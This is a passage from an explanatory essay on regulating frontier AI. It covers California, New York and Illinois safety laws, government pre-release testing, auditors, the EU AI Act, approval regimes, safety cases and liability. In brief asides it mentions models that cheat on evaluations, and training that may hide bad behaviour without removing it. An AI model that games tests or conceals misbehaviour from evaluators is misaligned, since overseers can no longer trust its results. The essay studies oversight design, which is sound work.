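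The RAISE Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must register with the office and pay fees to fund it, and it will issue regulations and publish annual reports, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains. The office could prove more valuable than the short deadline, because if developers' first reports are uninformative, its own income and power to make rules may allow it to require better ones.

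Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It repeats most of California's wording, including the narrow definition of an incident, but adds yearly independent audits. It also requires risk assessment summaries to be machine-readable, so researchers could collect and compare them automatically.

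| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
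| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports.

A 72-hour reporting deadline helps officials contain an incident but adds little to the science of safety evaluation. In California and Illinois, an incident report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. Researchers would need to know what the model was doing, which safeguards failed and whether earlier tests had shown warning signs. Neither law requires developers to provide that information, even at a later date.

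### Employees who see a problem

Employees may know things that aren't written down, such as that a safety test was cut short to meet a launch date. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

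Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show the reports every quarter to all directors except those accused in them.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If the company is breaking a law, California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer on another team who reports a danger. But a company can create a serious danger while following its published plan exactly, and SB 53 would not protect that engineer for reporting it.

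The law probably doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluators either. If METR's staff had found a serious danger in GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI wanted to keep secret, they might have had to choose between keeping their confidentiality agreement and warning the public.

Whistleblowers can reach officials within hours, much faster than a quarterly summary, but they usually provide only a lead. Someone with technical skill and access to the company's records still has to check whether the whistleblower is right.

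### Testing by governments

A government that tests models itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

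Classified testing is especially useful for assessing weapons risks. A government laboratory can ask a model questions that no private evaluator may lawfully see, and check the answers against classified information. But other researchers cannot repeat or criticise tests they cannot see, so classified tests can inform a decision about one model but do little to improve evaluation science.

Congress has also not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, and CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, made the point about resources to CNN in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). She thought the new agreements might help by bringing in more resources. That would make CAISI depend partly on the companies.

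On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added another route. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

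The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when selected partners get the model, possibly well before the public does. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A month is long enough to run a benchmark or a simulated cyberattack, but too short for a study like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which the lab work alone ran from June to August.

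*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rules out mandatory licensing but still lays the groundwork for it, because a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous. The benchmark must be valid to do that, but outside researchers cannot check a classified test for the kind of flaw that Desai and colleagues found in public ones. Secrecy helps prevent developers from training their models to do well on the test's tasks. The government could still have independent scientists with security clearances review the benchmark and publish their verdict on its methods.

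The government also kept the voluntary framework itself secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finalised the document in August but had not published it by 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

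### Access that depends on goodwill

The question about foreign governments had already arisen in Britain. AISI supplies much of the public evidence about what frontier models can do, but its work depends on companies choosing to cooperate. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first submitting it to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, calls this the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had not explained the decision. The British government replied that AISI still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

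Later that month the problem seemed to be spreading. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that AISI would not get to test new models from either company because the White House wanted American testing to come first. If that is right, the companies may have been willing to share their models. A voluntary arrangement can fail when another government objects, even if both the developer and the tester want it to continue.

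Missing a model also makes the evidence about other models less reliable. If AISI cannot test the most capable models, its estimates of how fast cyber abilities are growing will be too low. The untested models are unlikely to be a random sample, since governments and companies have the most reason to restrict the models they consider most dangerous.

Critics in the United States make nearly the opposite complaint, that testing is no longer voluntary. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describe the result as licensing in practice. An article in Just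 Security argues that a formal requirement would have to rest on an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

Informal pressure may stop a dangerous release, but it produces poor evidence. Officials don't have to publish the test that worried them or the reasons for their decision, so nobody can learn whether they were right. A statute could instead give a government institute the right to test every frontier model and publish what it safely can, but not the power to block a release. That would fill the gaps in the evidence left by untested models, and legislators could debate the harder question of mandatory approval separately.

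### Paying an outsider to check

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent private auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have worked with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

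The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. State officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version.

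A 2025 California Assembly committee analysis shows that one draft of SB 53 also required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law dropped them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois has allowed about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, far less than the California draft did.

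Letting a company choose and pay its auditor creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if no single payment depends on the result. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

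Illinois could copy the random assignment and the central fund, perhaps financing the fund by raising the fees that large developers will have to pay the state from 2027. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A technician can show that an auditor was wrong by measuring the smoke from a chimney again, but there is no comparable measurement of catastrophic risk. A second team could at least check the facts in an audit, such as whether the company ran the tests it claimed.

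### Following a plan and having a good one

An honest auditor with full access could confirm that a developer followed its safety framework without being able to say whether the framework is good enough. Illinois does not require audit reports to assess whether the company's tests would detect a dangerous model or whether its safeguards would contain one. The legislature could have required that assessment, but auditors would have had no agreed method for making it.

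The value of a compliance audit therefore depends on the quality of the plan. In the earlier example, one model in ten is dangerous and the test never raises a false alarm. Suppose that without audits, companies skip the test a fifth of the time and release the model as if it had passed, and that with audits, they always run the test.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a released model is dangerous, without audits | With audits |
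|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3.0 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 30 percent | 7.8 percent | 7.2 percent |

The audit removes almost two thirds of the remaining risk if the test is good but less than a tenth if it is poor, even though the auditor does the same work and would sign the same statement in both cases.

Compliance audits may also make the plans worse by rewarding vagueness. In all three states the law relies on a plan that the company writes for itself, and in California and Illinois a company that breaks its plan can face a penalty. A developer that promises 300 attempts to break its safeguards and makes only 290 has broken its plan, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can make 50 and pass. Companies therefore have a reason to replace specific commitments with vague ones whenever they revise their plans. Publishing the plans discourages this to some extent, since rivals and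 researchers can point out which companies have become vaguer.

These are reasons to expect less from audits, but not to give them up. Companies sometimes fail to follow their own procedures, and an auditor can discover that without any advance in evaluation science. Audits could also produce evidence about whether the plans work. An auditor could record how often the developer's tests missed a problem that later appeared in use, and list the assumptions the company's conclusions depend on. If auditors used a common format, a regulator could combine results across companies and learn which tests tend to fail.

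### Licensing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private firms a much larger role in regulation. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack accountability. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and any that failed to meet the government's targets would lose their licence.

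Private regulation could work well where accidents are frequent enough to count. If one private regulator's clients have twice as many data leaks as another's, officials will soon know. The government needs to understand only the results, and the private regulators can change their technical methods without waiting for a new rule.

Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge private regulators by their track records. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 1 percent a year and a careless one lets it rise to 3 percent. The chance of a clean record after ten years is 90 percent for the good regulator and 74 percent for the careless one. The careless one would probably be cheaper and less demanding, so it might have attracted most of the clients by then. Competition would then reward leniency for years before the government had any reason to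 withdraw the careless regulator's licence.

To judge private regulators sooner, the government could have its own scientists plant dangerous abilities in test models and license only the regulators that find most of them. The same method could estimate what share of dangerous abilities evaluators catch. But to run the test, the government would need some of the technical expertise that relying on private regulators was meant to make unnecessary.

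California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled this proposal. The original version would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models as safe, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage those models caused. This reward encourages companies to take part without compelling them. But if the certifiers cannot tell which models are safe, the public loses some of the protection of liability and gains little in exchange. Companies would gain most from certification of models they privately thought might cause harm.

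AB 1405, another 2025 bill, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, more modestly proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. The public register would create a record of who had audited whom, though it wouldn't show that an auditor is competent. Officials would need that record to notice that an auditor never criticises its clients.

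### Evaluators inside the company

All of these schemes need people who understand frontier models well enough to find what a developer has missed, and most of those people work for developers or used to. Conflict-of-interest rules strict enough to exclude them all would leave a government few experts to choose from. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to lead CAISI, and was forced out after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Governments would do better to require such experts to sell their shares and to keep them away from decisions about their former employer for a fixed time.

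Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company would make better use of the few experts available. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training, read its raw reasoning and see how staff used it before release, whereas an annual auditor sees the records a company has prepared, usually months after the event. METR thinks evaluators need this much access to tell whether training has removed a model's bad behaviour or only hidden it.

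Evaluators who work inside a company can also lose their independence more easily. After years of sharing an office with the developer's staff, they may come to see risks as the staff do, or hope for a job there. If the company selects them, pays them and can end their access, they have a reason to avoid serious conflict with it. A regulator could reduce these pressures by appointing the evaluators, paying them from fees charged to the whole industry and moving them between companies every year or two.

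Outside evaluators would also need a legal right to report a danger to the government without the company's permission. States could provide much of that protection by extending the definition of a covered employee to include these evaluators and barring confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking to officials.

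## What can the law require when no one knows which tests suffice?

An auditor can only check whether a company did what the law required. A legislature can require a developer to run a named test (a prescriptive rule), act responsibly (a broad principle), plan for the danger (management-based regulation), get permission before release (approval regulation), or pay for harm afterwards (liability). A prescriptive rule works only if someone knows in advance which test reveals the danger. Liability doesn't require a test before release, but a court has to work out later what caused the harm.

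### Deciding before or after people act

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their exact meaning is settled. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know what it requires before they set off, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because its exact meaning is settled only when a court judges a particular driver. A standard here is an open-ended duty, not a technical standard, and writers on AI regulation usually call it a principle.

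Kaplow compares rules and principles by the cost of information. Under a rule, the government works out once what conduct is safe, and everyone can look it up. Under a principle, each company and each court has to work it out for itself. If a rule costs *R* to develop and *r* each time someone applies it, and a principle costs *P* and *p*, the rule is cheaper once people have applied it more than (*R* − *P*)/(*p* − *r*) times.

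Suppose a testing rule costs $10 million to develop and $100,000 per model to apply, while a principle costs $1 million to write and $400,000 per model in legal and expert fees. The rule becomes cheaper after 30 models. If the law covers 20 models a year, the rule has to stay valid for 18 months to recover its higher upfront cost. If new models make the test obsolete within a year, the principle costs less.

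The formula assumes that lawmakers can find the right rule by spending money on research. In 2024, California's legislators could not have learned which test reliably finds dangerous models, whatever they spent, because nobody knew. A rule written without that knowledge will stop some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. A principle avoids fixing that mistake in law, but a company that has to take "reasonable" precautions must still choose a test without knowing which one works, and a court looking back after a disaster may find the right choice more obvious than it was. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules.

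### Making the company plan

Management-based regulation requires a frontier developer to find out how its model could cause harm, decide what to do about it, and then do it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts this approach with technology-based regulation, which tells firms what methods to use, and performance-based regulation, which sets the result they must achieve. A technology-based law might require the developer to install a particular filter, while a performance-based law might require it to keep dangerous answers below one in a million.

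Coglianese and Lazer studied management-based regulation in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. This approach makes most sense where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for one method to suit them all. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is less obvious, since there are few developers and they build their models in similar ways. But models change so fast that a method that suits a company's current model may not suit its next one.

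Coglianese and Lazer write in an earlier version of their paper that this kind of law moves discretion from the regulator to the company, though the government still has to provide guidelines for judging how the company manages its risks. They conclude that regulators must get involved at several stages of production, partly because "good management" is ambiguous. California's SB 53 leaves the developer to resolve most of that ambiguity, because it gives no official the power to reject a poor framework.

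The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, follows much the same pattern. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reports support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks of this kind, but considers the timing uncertain under divided government.

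*Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) compared plants in US states that required planning for toxic chemicals with plants in states that did not. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more than the others. That is encouraging, but a plant manager can measure the chemicals that leave the site and see whether the plan is working, even when the firm chooses its own methods. A developer planning against a catastrophe that has never happened gets no such feedback. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought that even for pollution, the gains were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make these strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

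### Starting with principles and adding rules

A law can be more detailed in some parts than in others, and its level of detail can change over time. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that governments start by requiring frontier developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers comply, with powers to investigate and to correct bad practice. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would urgently build their own expertise and make the law more specific as good practice emerged.

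How detailed the law should be depends on the subject. Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine safety practices and think the law can already list the kinds of information that developers must report. They think it can also be fairly detailed about how outsiders report ordinary software flaws, because companies have run such schemes for years. They favor moderately detailed rules on security, since national security experts know a great deal about protecting secrets but less about attacks specific to AI. They would keep the rules on preventing misuse abstract, because the best techniques keep changing.

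They rest the proposal on seven assumptions:

1. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators lack expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
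7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say that a law with more rules might be preferable if three conditions were met together: adequate safety measures existed and officials could write them down, people outside the companies could improve safety methods as well as the companies could, and legal certainty was a main aim of the policy. On balance, they did not think all three conditions were met in 2024.

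The first two assumptions look sound in hindsight, since evaluators in 2026 still could not agree on how to score a model that cheats. The sixth is weaker. An official does not need to know the ideal test to see that a company never tested for biological weapons. But when two companies use different tests and both report that their models are safe, judging which of them did enough takes nearly the same knowledge as writing the rule. Close oversight is therefore better at catching obvious gaps than at settling borderline cases.

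Schuett and colleagues admit that the fourth assumption also counts against both principles and rules. A company that puts profit before safety will interpret a vague principle in its own favor, and it will treat a detailed rule as a box to tick. Their proposal relies on oversight to deal with the first problem, so it makes sense only as a whole. If a government adopted the principles but delayed hiring the expensive staff needed for oversight, each company could interpret the law for itself.

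### Europe's moving yardstick

The European Union has put a version of this approach into force with its AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer writing for The Platform Law Blog, lists these duties as model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to carry them out, but the European Commission published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply.

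The code's safety and security chapter is mostly management-based. A company writes a safety framework, identifies how its model could cause large-scale harm, and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then evaluates the model, adds safeguards, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why release is justified.

Unlike SB 53, the chapter requires the framework and the evaluations to be "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. For instance, when researchers find a better way to elicit a model's full ability, a developer that keeps using the old way may fall short of the requirement even if the code hasn't been amended. A company may also depart from a method in the code if it can show that its own works at least as well.

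A company can meet a standard tied to the state of the art even when the state of the art is inadequate. If the best available test catches 30 percent of dangerous models, a company that uses it has met the standard and may still release a dangerous model. The companies also do much of the research that defines the state of the art, so if all of them underinvest in safety, the standard rises slowly. Public evaluators such as AISI can raise it, provided they get access to the models.

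The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. These powers let the Commission declare a plan inadequate, so the meaning of "state of the art" will depend on how often its staff are confident enough to do so.

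The European duties also may not cover incidents in controlled test environments at all, and the attack on Hugging Face started in one. Huijts argues that the Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before a model reaches the market.

### Permission before release

Under all the designs so far, a company can release its model unless someone objects. Approval regulation instead requires the company to get permission first. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The approach is based on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines.

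Testing and the veto strengthen each other. A firm that needs approval has reason to run more tests than it otherwise would, and to run them in the way the regulator prefers. Drug companies also behave well because they will soon need approval for another product. Frontier developers would have the same incentive, since they release new models every few months and earn most from the latest ones. Conditions also look favourable for now because there are few frontier developers, and training a frontier model uses so much computing power that data centre owners could notice an unreported training run.

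The other conditions fit less well:

- **The product.** A drug is a particular molecule, and it stays the same after approval. A customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may make it more dangerous, and it is unclear how large a change creates a new product.
- **The measurements.** Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for. They can define liver damage, estimate how often a medicine causes it, and predict what happens to the patients. For frontier AI, nobody has a full list of the possible harms, let alone their probabilities.
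- **Enforcement.** The regulator must be able to see who is developing and testing what. US agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even drug companies often fall behind. Five years after the FDA approved a group of medicines in 2008, firms had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests covered only the scenarios people had imagined, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Better tests could supply some of the missing conditions, and governments can learn from lighter forms of regulation in the meantime.

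A veto can still do some good with a mediocre test. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and a cautious regulator's test stops six of them but also stops 27 of the 90 safe ones. The public then faces four dangerous models instead of ten, but the regulator holds back more than four safe models for each dangerous one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm would be and how long the safe models have to wait. Calling the 67 approved models safe would still be wrong, since about 6 percent of them are dangerous.

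Congress has considered giving officials such a veto before. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have set up a federal office to evaluate models and barred the release of risky ones, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. It lapsed when that Congress ended. A later Senate bill, S.2938, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system until its developer had given the government the required information, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to the text on congress.wiki.

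The most recent attempt is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. In June, Gottheimer had complained that President Trump's AI executive order was purely voluntary and "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model before its first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

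The NSA would have 30 days to review a model. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency could extend a review only once, by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could still release it.

That last provision determines who benefits from uncertainty. A drug company cannot sell a drug if its evidence is inconclusive. Under Gottheimer's bill, an NSA team that was still unsure on the sixtieth day could either recommend restrictions it might struggle to justify or let the deadline pass. The provision sensibly prevents an agency from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But officials are most likely to run out of time on a model with new and puzzling abilities, which is the kind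 the bill is meant to catch.

How often that happened would depend heavily on what counts as a substantial modification. If five developers each submitted four models or updates a year and the average review took 45 days, the NSA would have two to three reviews running on average. If every monthly update counted, it would have more than seven. Congress could reduce the risk by pausing the review deadline while a developer withheld information, and by limiting a model to a small number of monitored customers until its review was complete.

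### A safety case, step by step

Regulators usually decide whether to approve something by reading a file of evidence. Schuett and colleagues suggest that frontier AI developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer chooses the tests but has to explain why they support its conclusion.

Imagine a developer that wants to offer a model through its own servers, and consider a single danger, that someone uses the model to shut down a town's water supply. The developer could build its case like this:

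1. It states a claim precise enough to be wrong. In the first year, it expects fewer than 0.1 successful attacks that use the model, or less than one in ten years.
2. It breaks the claim into parts. For an attack to succeed, someone has to try, get past the model's filters, and get the model to complete the attack.
3. It gives evidence for each part. Security agencies expect at most 100 serious attempts a year. Testers failed to get past the filters in 300 tries, so the chance of doing so is probably below 1 percent. With the filters off, the model failed all 60 runs of a simulated attack, so its chance of success is probably below 5 percent.
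4. It combines the parts. 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 is 0.05, half the limit.
5. It lists what the calculation takes for granted and what would make it withdraw the claim, such as a customer getting past the filters.

The multiplication assumes that getting past the filters and completing the attack are unrelated. But perhaps only expert hackers can get past the filters, and those experts could also guide the model through the attack. If they always succeeded, the expected number of attacks would be 100 × 0.01 × 1, or one a year, ten times the limit. Or there might be 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, which would raise the original figure to 0.5. Either objection defeats the safety case, even though the test results stay the same.

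The summary "passed cyber testing" would have hidden both problems. But a safety case can also make a weak conclusion look rigorous, because its writers choose which objections to answer and want the release to go ahead. The regulator needs its own specialists, or paid outsiders, to look for the objections the developer left out.

### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that the law require developers to state the main assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and to justify each one. A developer would have to stop if its evaluations showed unacceptable danger or if it could not adequately justify the assumptions.

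Barnett and Thiergart themselves think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well. A strictly applied duty to stop would therefore halt much of frontier development, which comes close to the strong precautionary principle. A legislature that didn't want to go that far could still require the declaration and let the regulator decide what should follow from it.

Outsiders could then test the assumptions one at a time. To check elicitation, the regulator could give a second team the same model and budget. One genuine success on a task the developer said the model couldn't do would refute that claim. The developer of the water-supply model could offer a reward to anyone who got past the model's filters. Researchers could check a proxy task by comparing its results with those from a small trial of the real activity, or of a harmless version of it.

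Lawmakers can write a precise rule today without knowing which test suffices. It can require a developer to state its assumptions, keep the records that support them and let a qualified team try to prove them wrong.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Under liability law, the state doesn't have to know what a safe model looks like, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find out. This works reasonably well for harms that are common, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for, but catastrophes meet none of these conditions.

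First, the company may not be able to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause a catastrophe that does $1,000 billion of damage. A safety measure that reduced the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would save society $5 billion on average, but it would save shareholders at most $250 million, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. If the measure cost $1 billion, they would reject it, though society would gain five times that. A company that expects to fail unless it releases its model before its rivals has even less reason to worry about a lawsuit years later.

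Proving the cause may be just as hard. In an ordinary civil case, the victim usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 5 to 8 percent and the attack succeeds, the probability that it would have failed without the model is only three in eight. The victims could lose even though the model made the attack 60 percent more likely to succeed. On this reasoning, a model has to more than double the chance of success before its developer is liable. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the central estimate was that AI multiplied novices' success on a typical task by about 1.4, which is well below that threshold.

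When it is hard to prove that a model caused the harm, courts can ask whether it was a substantial factor or divide the damages in proportion to the risk it added. Both approaches require an estimate of how much the model helped, so the measurement problem remains at trial. The developer's records of what the attacker asked would be the best evidence, which is a good reason to require companies to keep them.

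Compulsory insurance could let the company pay for more damage than it could alone, and an insurer might inspect its client more strictly than a busy regulator would. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. They would probably cap payouts at a small fraction of the worst-case loss. The United States handles a similar problem with nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, with a legal limit on the total. A shared fund would give frontier developers a reason to watch one another's safety, though the public would still bear any losses above the limit.

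In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller harms that came close to an uninsurable catastrophe, so that developers pay before a catastrophe, while they are still solvent. A court hearing a case about the Hugging Face attack, for example, could ask how much worse the same behaviour might have been. It would have to estimate the probability of that worse outcome with little more evidence than regulators have.

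Liability also discourages developers from declaring their assumptions. If a developer writes down the weak points of its safety case, people who sue it could use them as evidence, so its lawyers may advise it to write less. The law could counter this by treating an honest declaration as a sign of reasonable care and a missing one as a sign of negligence.

| Design | What someone must be able to measure | Who decides what is safe enough | When the regulator learns of failure | How it typically fails |
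|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | The danger, using the test the law names | Legislature or agency, in advance | At inspection if a company breaks the rule, but perhaps only after harm if the rule is wrong | Companies pass a test that is invalid or out of date |
| Broad principle | Whether a company's precautions were good enough | The company first, then a regulator or court | When officials review the company, or after harm | Officials lack the knowledge or staff to object |
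| Management-based duty | Whether the company followed its plan, and ideally whether the plan works | Mostly the company | Through reports and audits, which may miss a bad plan | A company faithfully follows a poor plan |
| Approval before release | The risk of a particular model before anyone uses it | The regulator | Before release if the tests work, otherwise after harm | Officials approve dangerous models, hold back safe ones or run out of time |
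| Liability after harm | The damage and what caused it | A court | After harm | The company cannot pay, or nobody can prove the cause |

### Are flexible duties just easy ones?

Developers have often preferred duties that let them choose the methods, and critics suspect this is because almost anything satisfies such duties. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo of California told a conference in September 2026 that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside auditing. Their agreement may mean that these measures are good, or that companies would have to do little to comply.

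The debate over SB 1047 gives some support to this suspicion. Anthropic wanted developers to write their own safety plans, which is defensible when nobody knows the right plan. But it also objected to letting courts issue orders before any harm occurred, which was one of the few ways to act on a bad plan in time. The company's position has since changed, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for binding regulation.

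A rigid rule can be just as easy to satisfy. If a law required a good score on the bias test BBQ, a developer could comply without making its model any less biased. How demanding a duty is depends less on its detail than on whether anyone can determine that a company has breached it. The European code and SB 53 both let developers write their own frameworks, but the Commission can reject a framework written under the code as inadequate and fine the company a share of its turnover.

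Fines don't fix another weakness of flexible duties, which is that only the company knows what a precaution would really cost, so it can exaggerate when a regulator asks what is reasonable. And if every developer spends little on testing, each can point to the others as proof that it followed normal industry practice. An outside standard and comparisons between developers both help. For example, a regulator could ask every developer to run one common test alongside its own. The results could show which companies try hardest to find problems, even if the common test was too unreliable to use for release decisions.

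The critics' charge can also be tested. Within a year or two of a flexible law taking effect, officials should be able to name plans they sent back, safeguards they made a company add or releases they delayed. If they can't, the duty was probably as easy to meet as the critics feared. The other explanation is that every developer wrote an adequate plan at the first attempt, which is unlikely given Anthropic's experience with its first framework.

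## Can a duty depend on a threshold that tests cannot settle?

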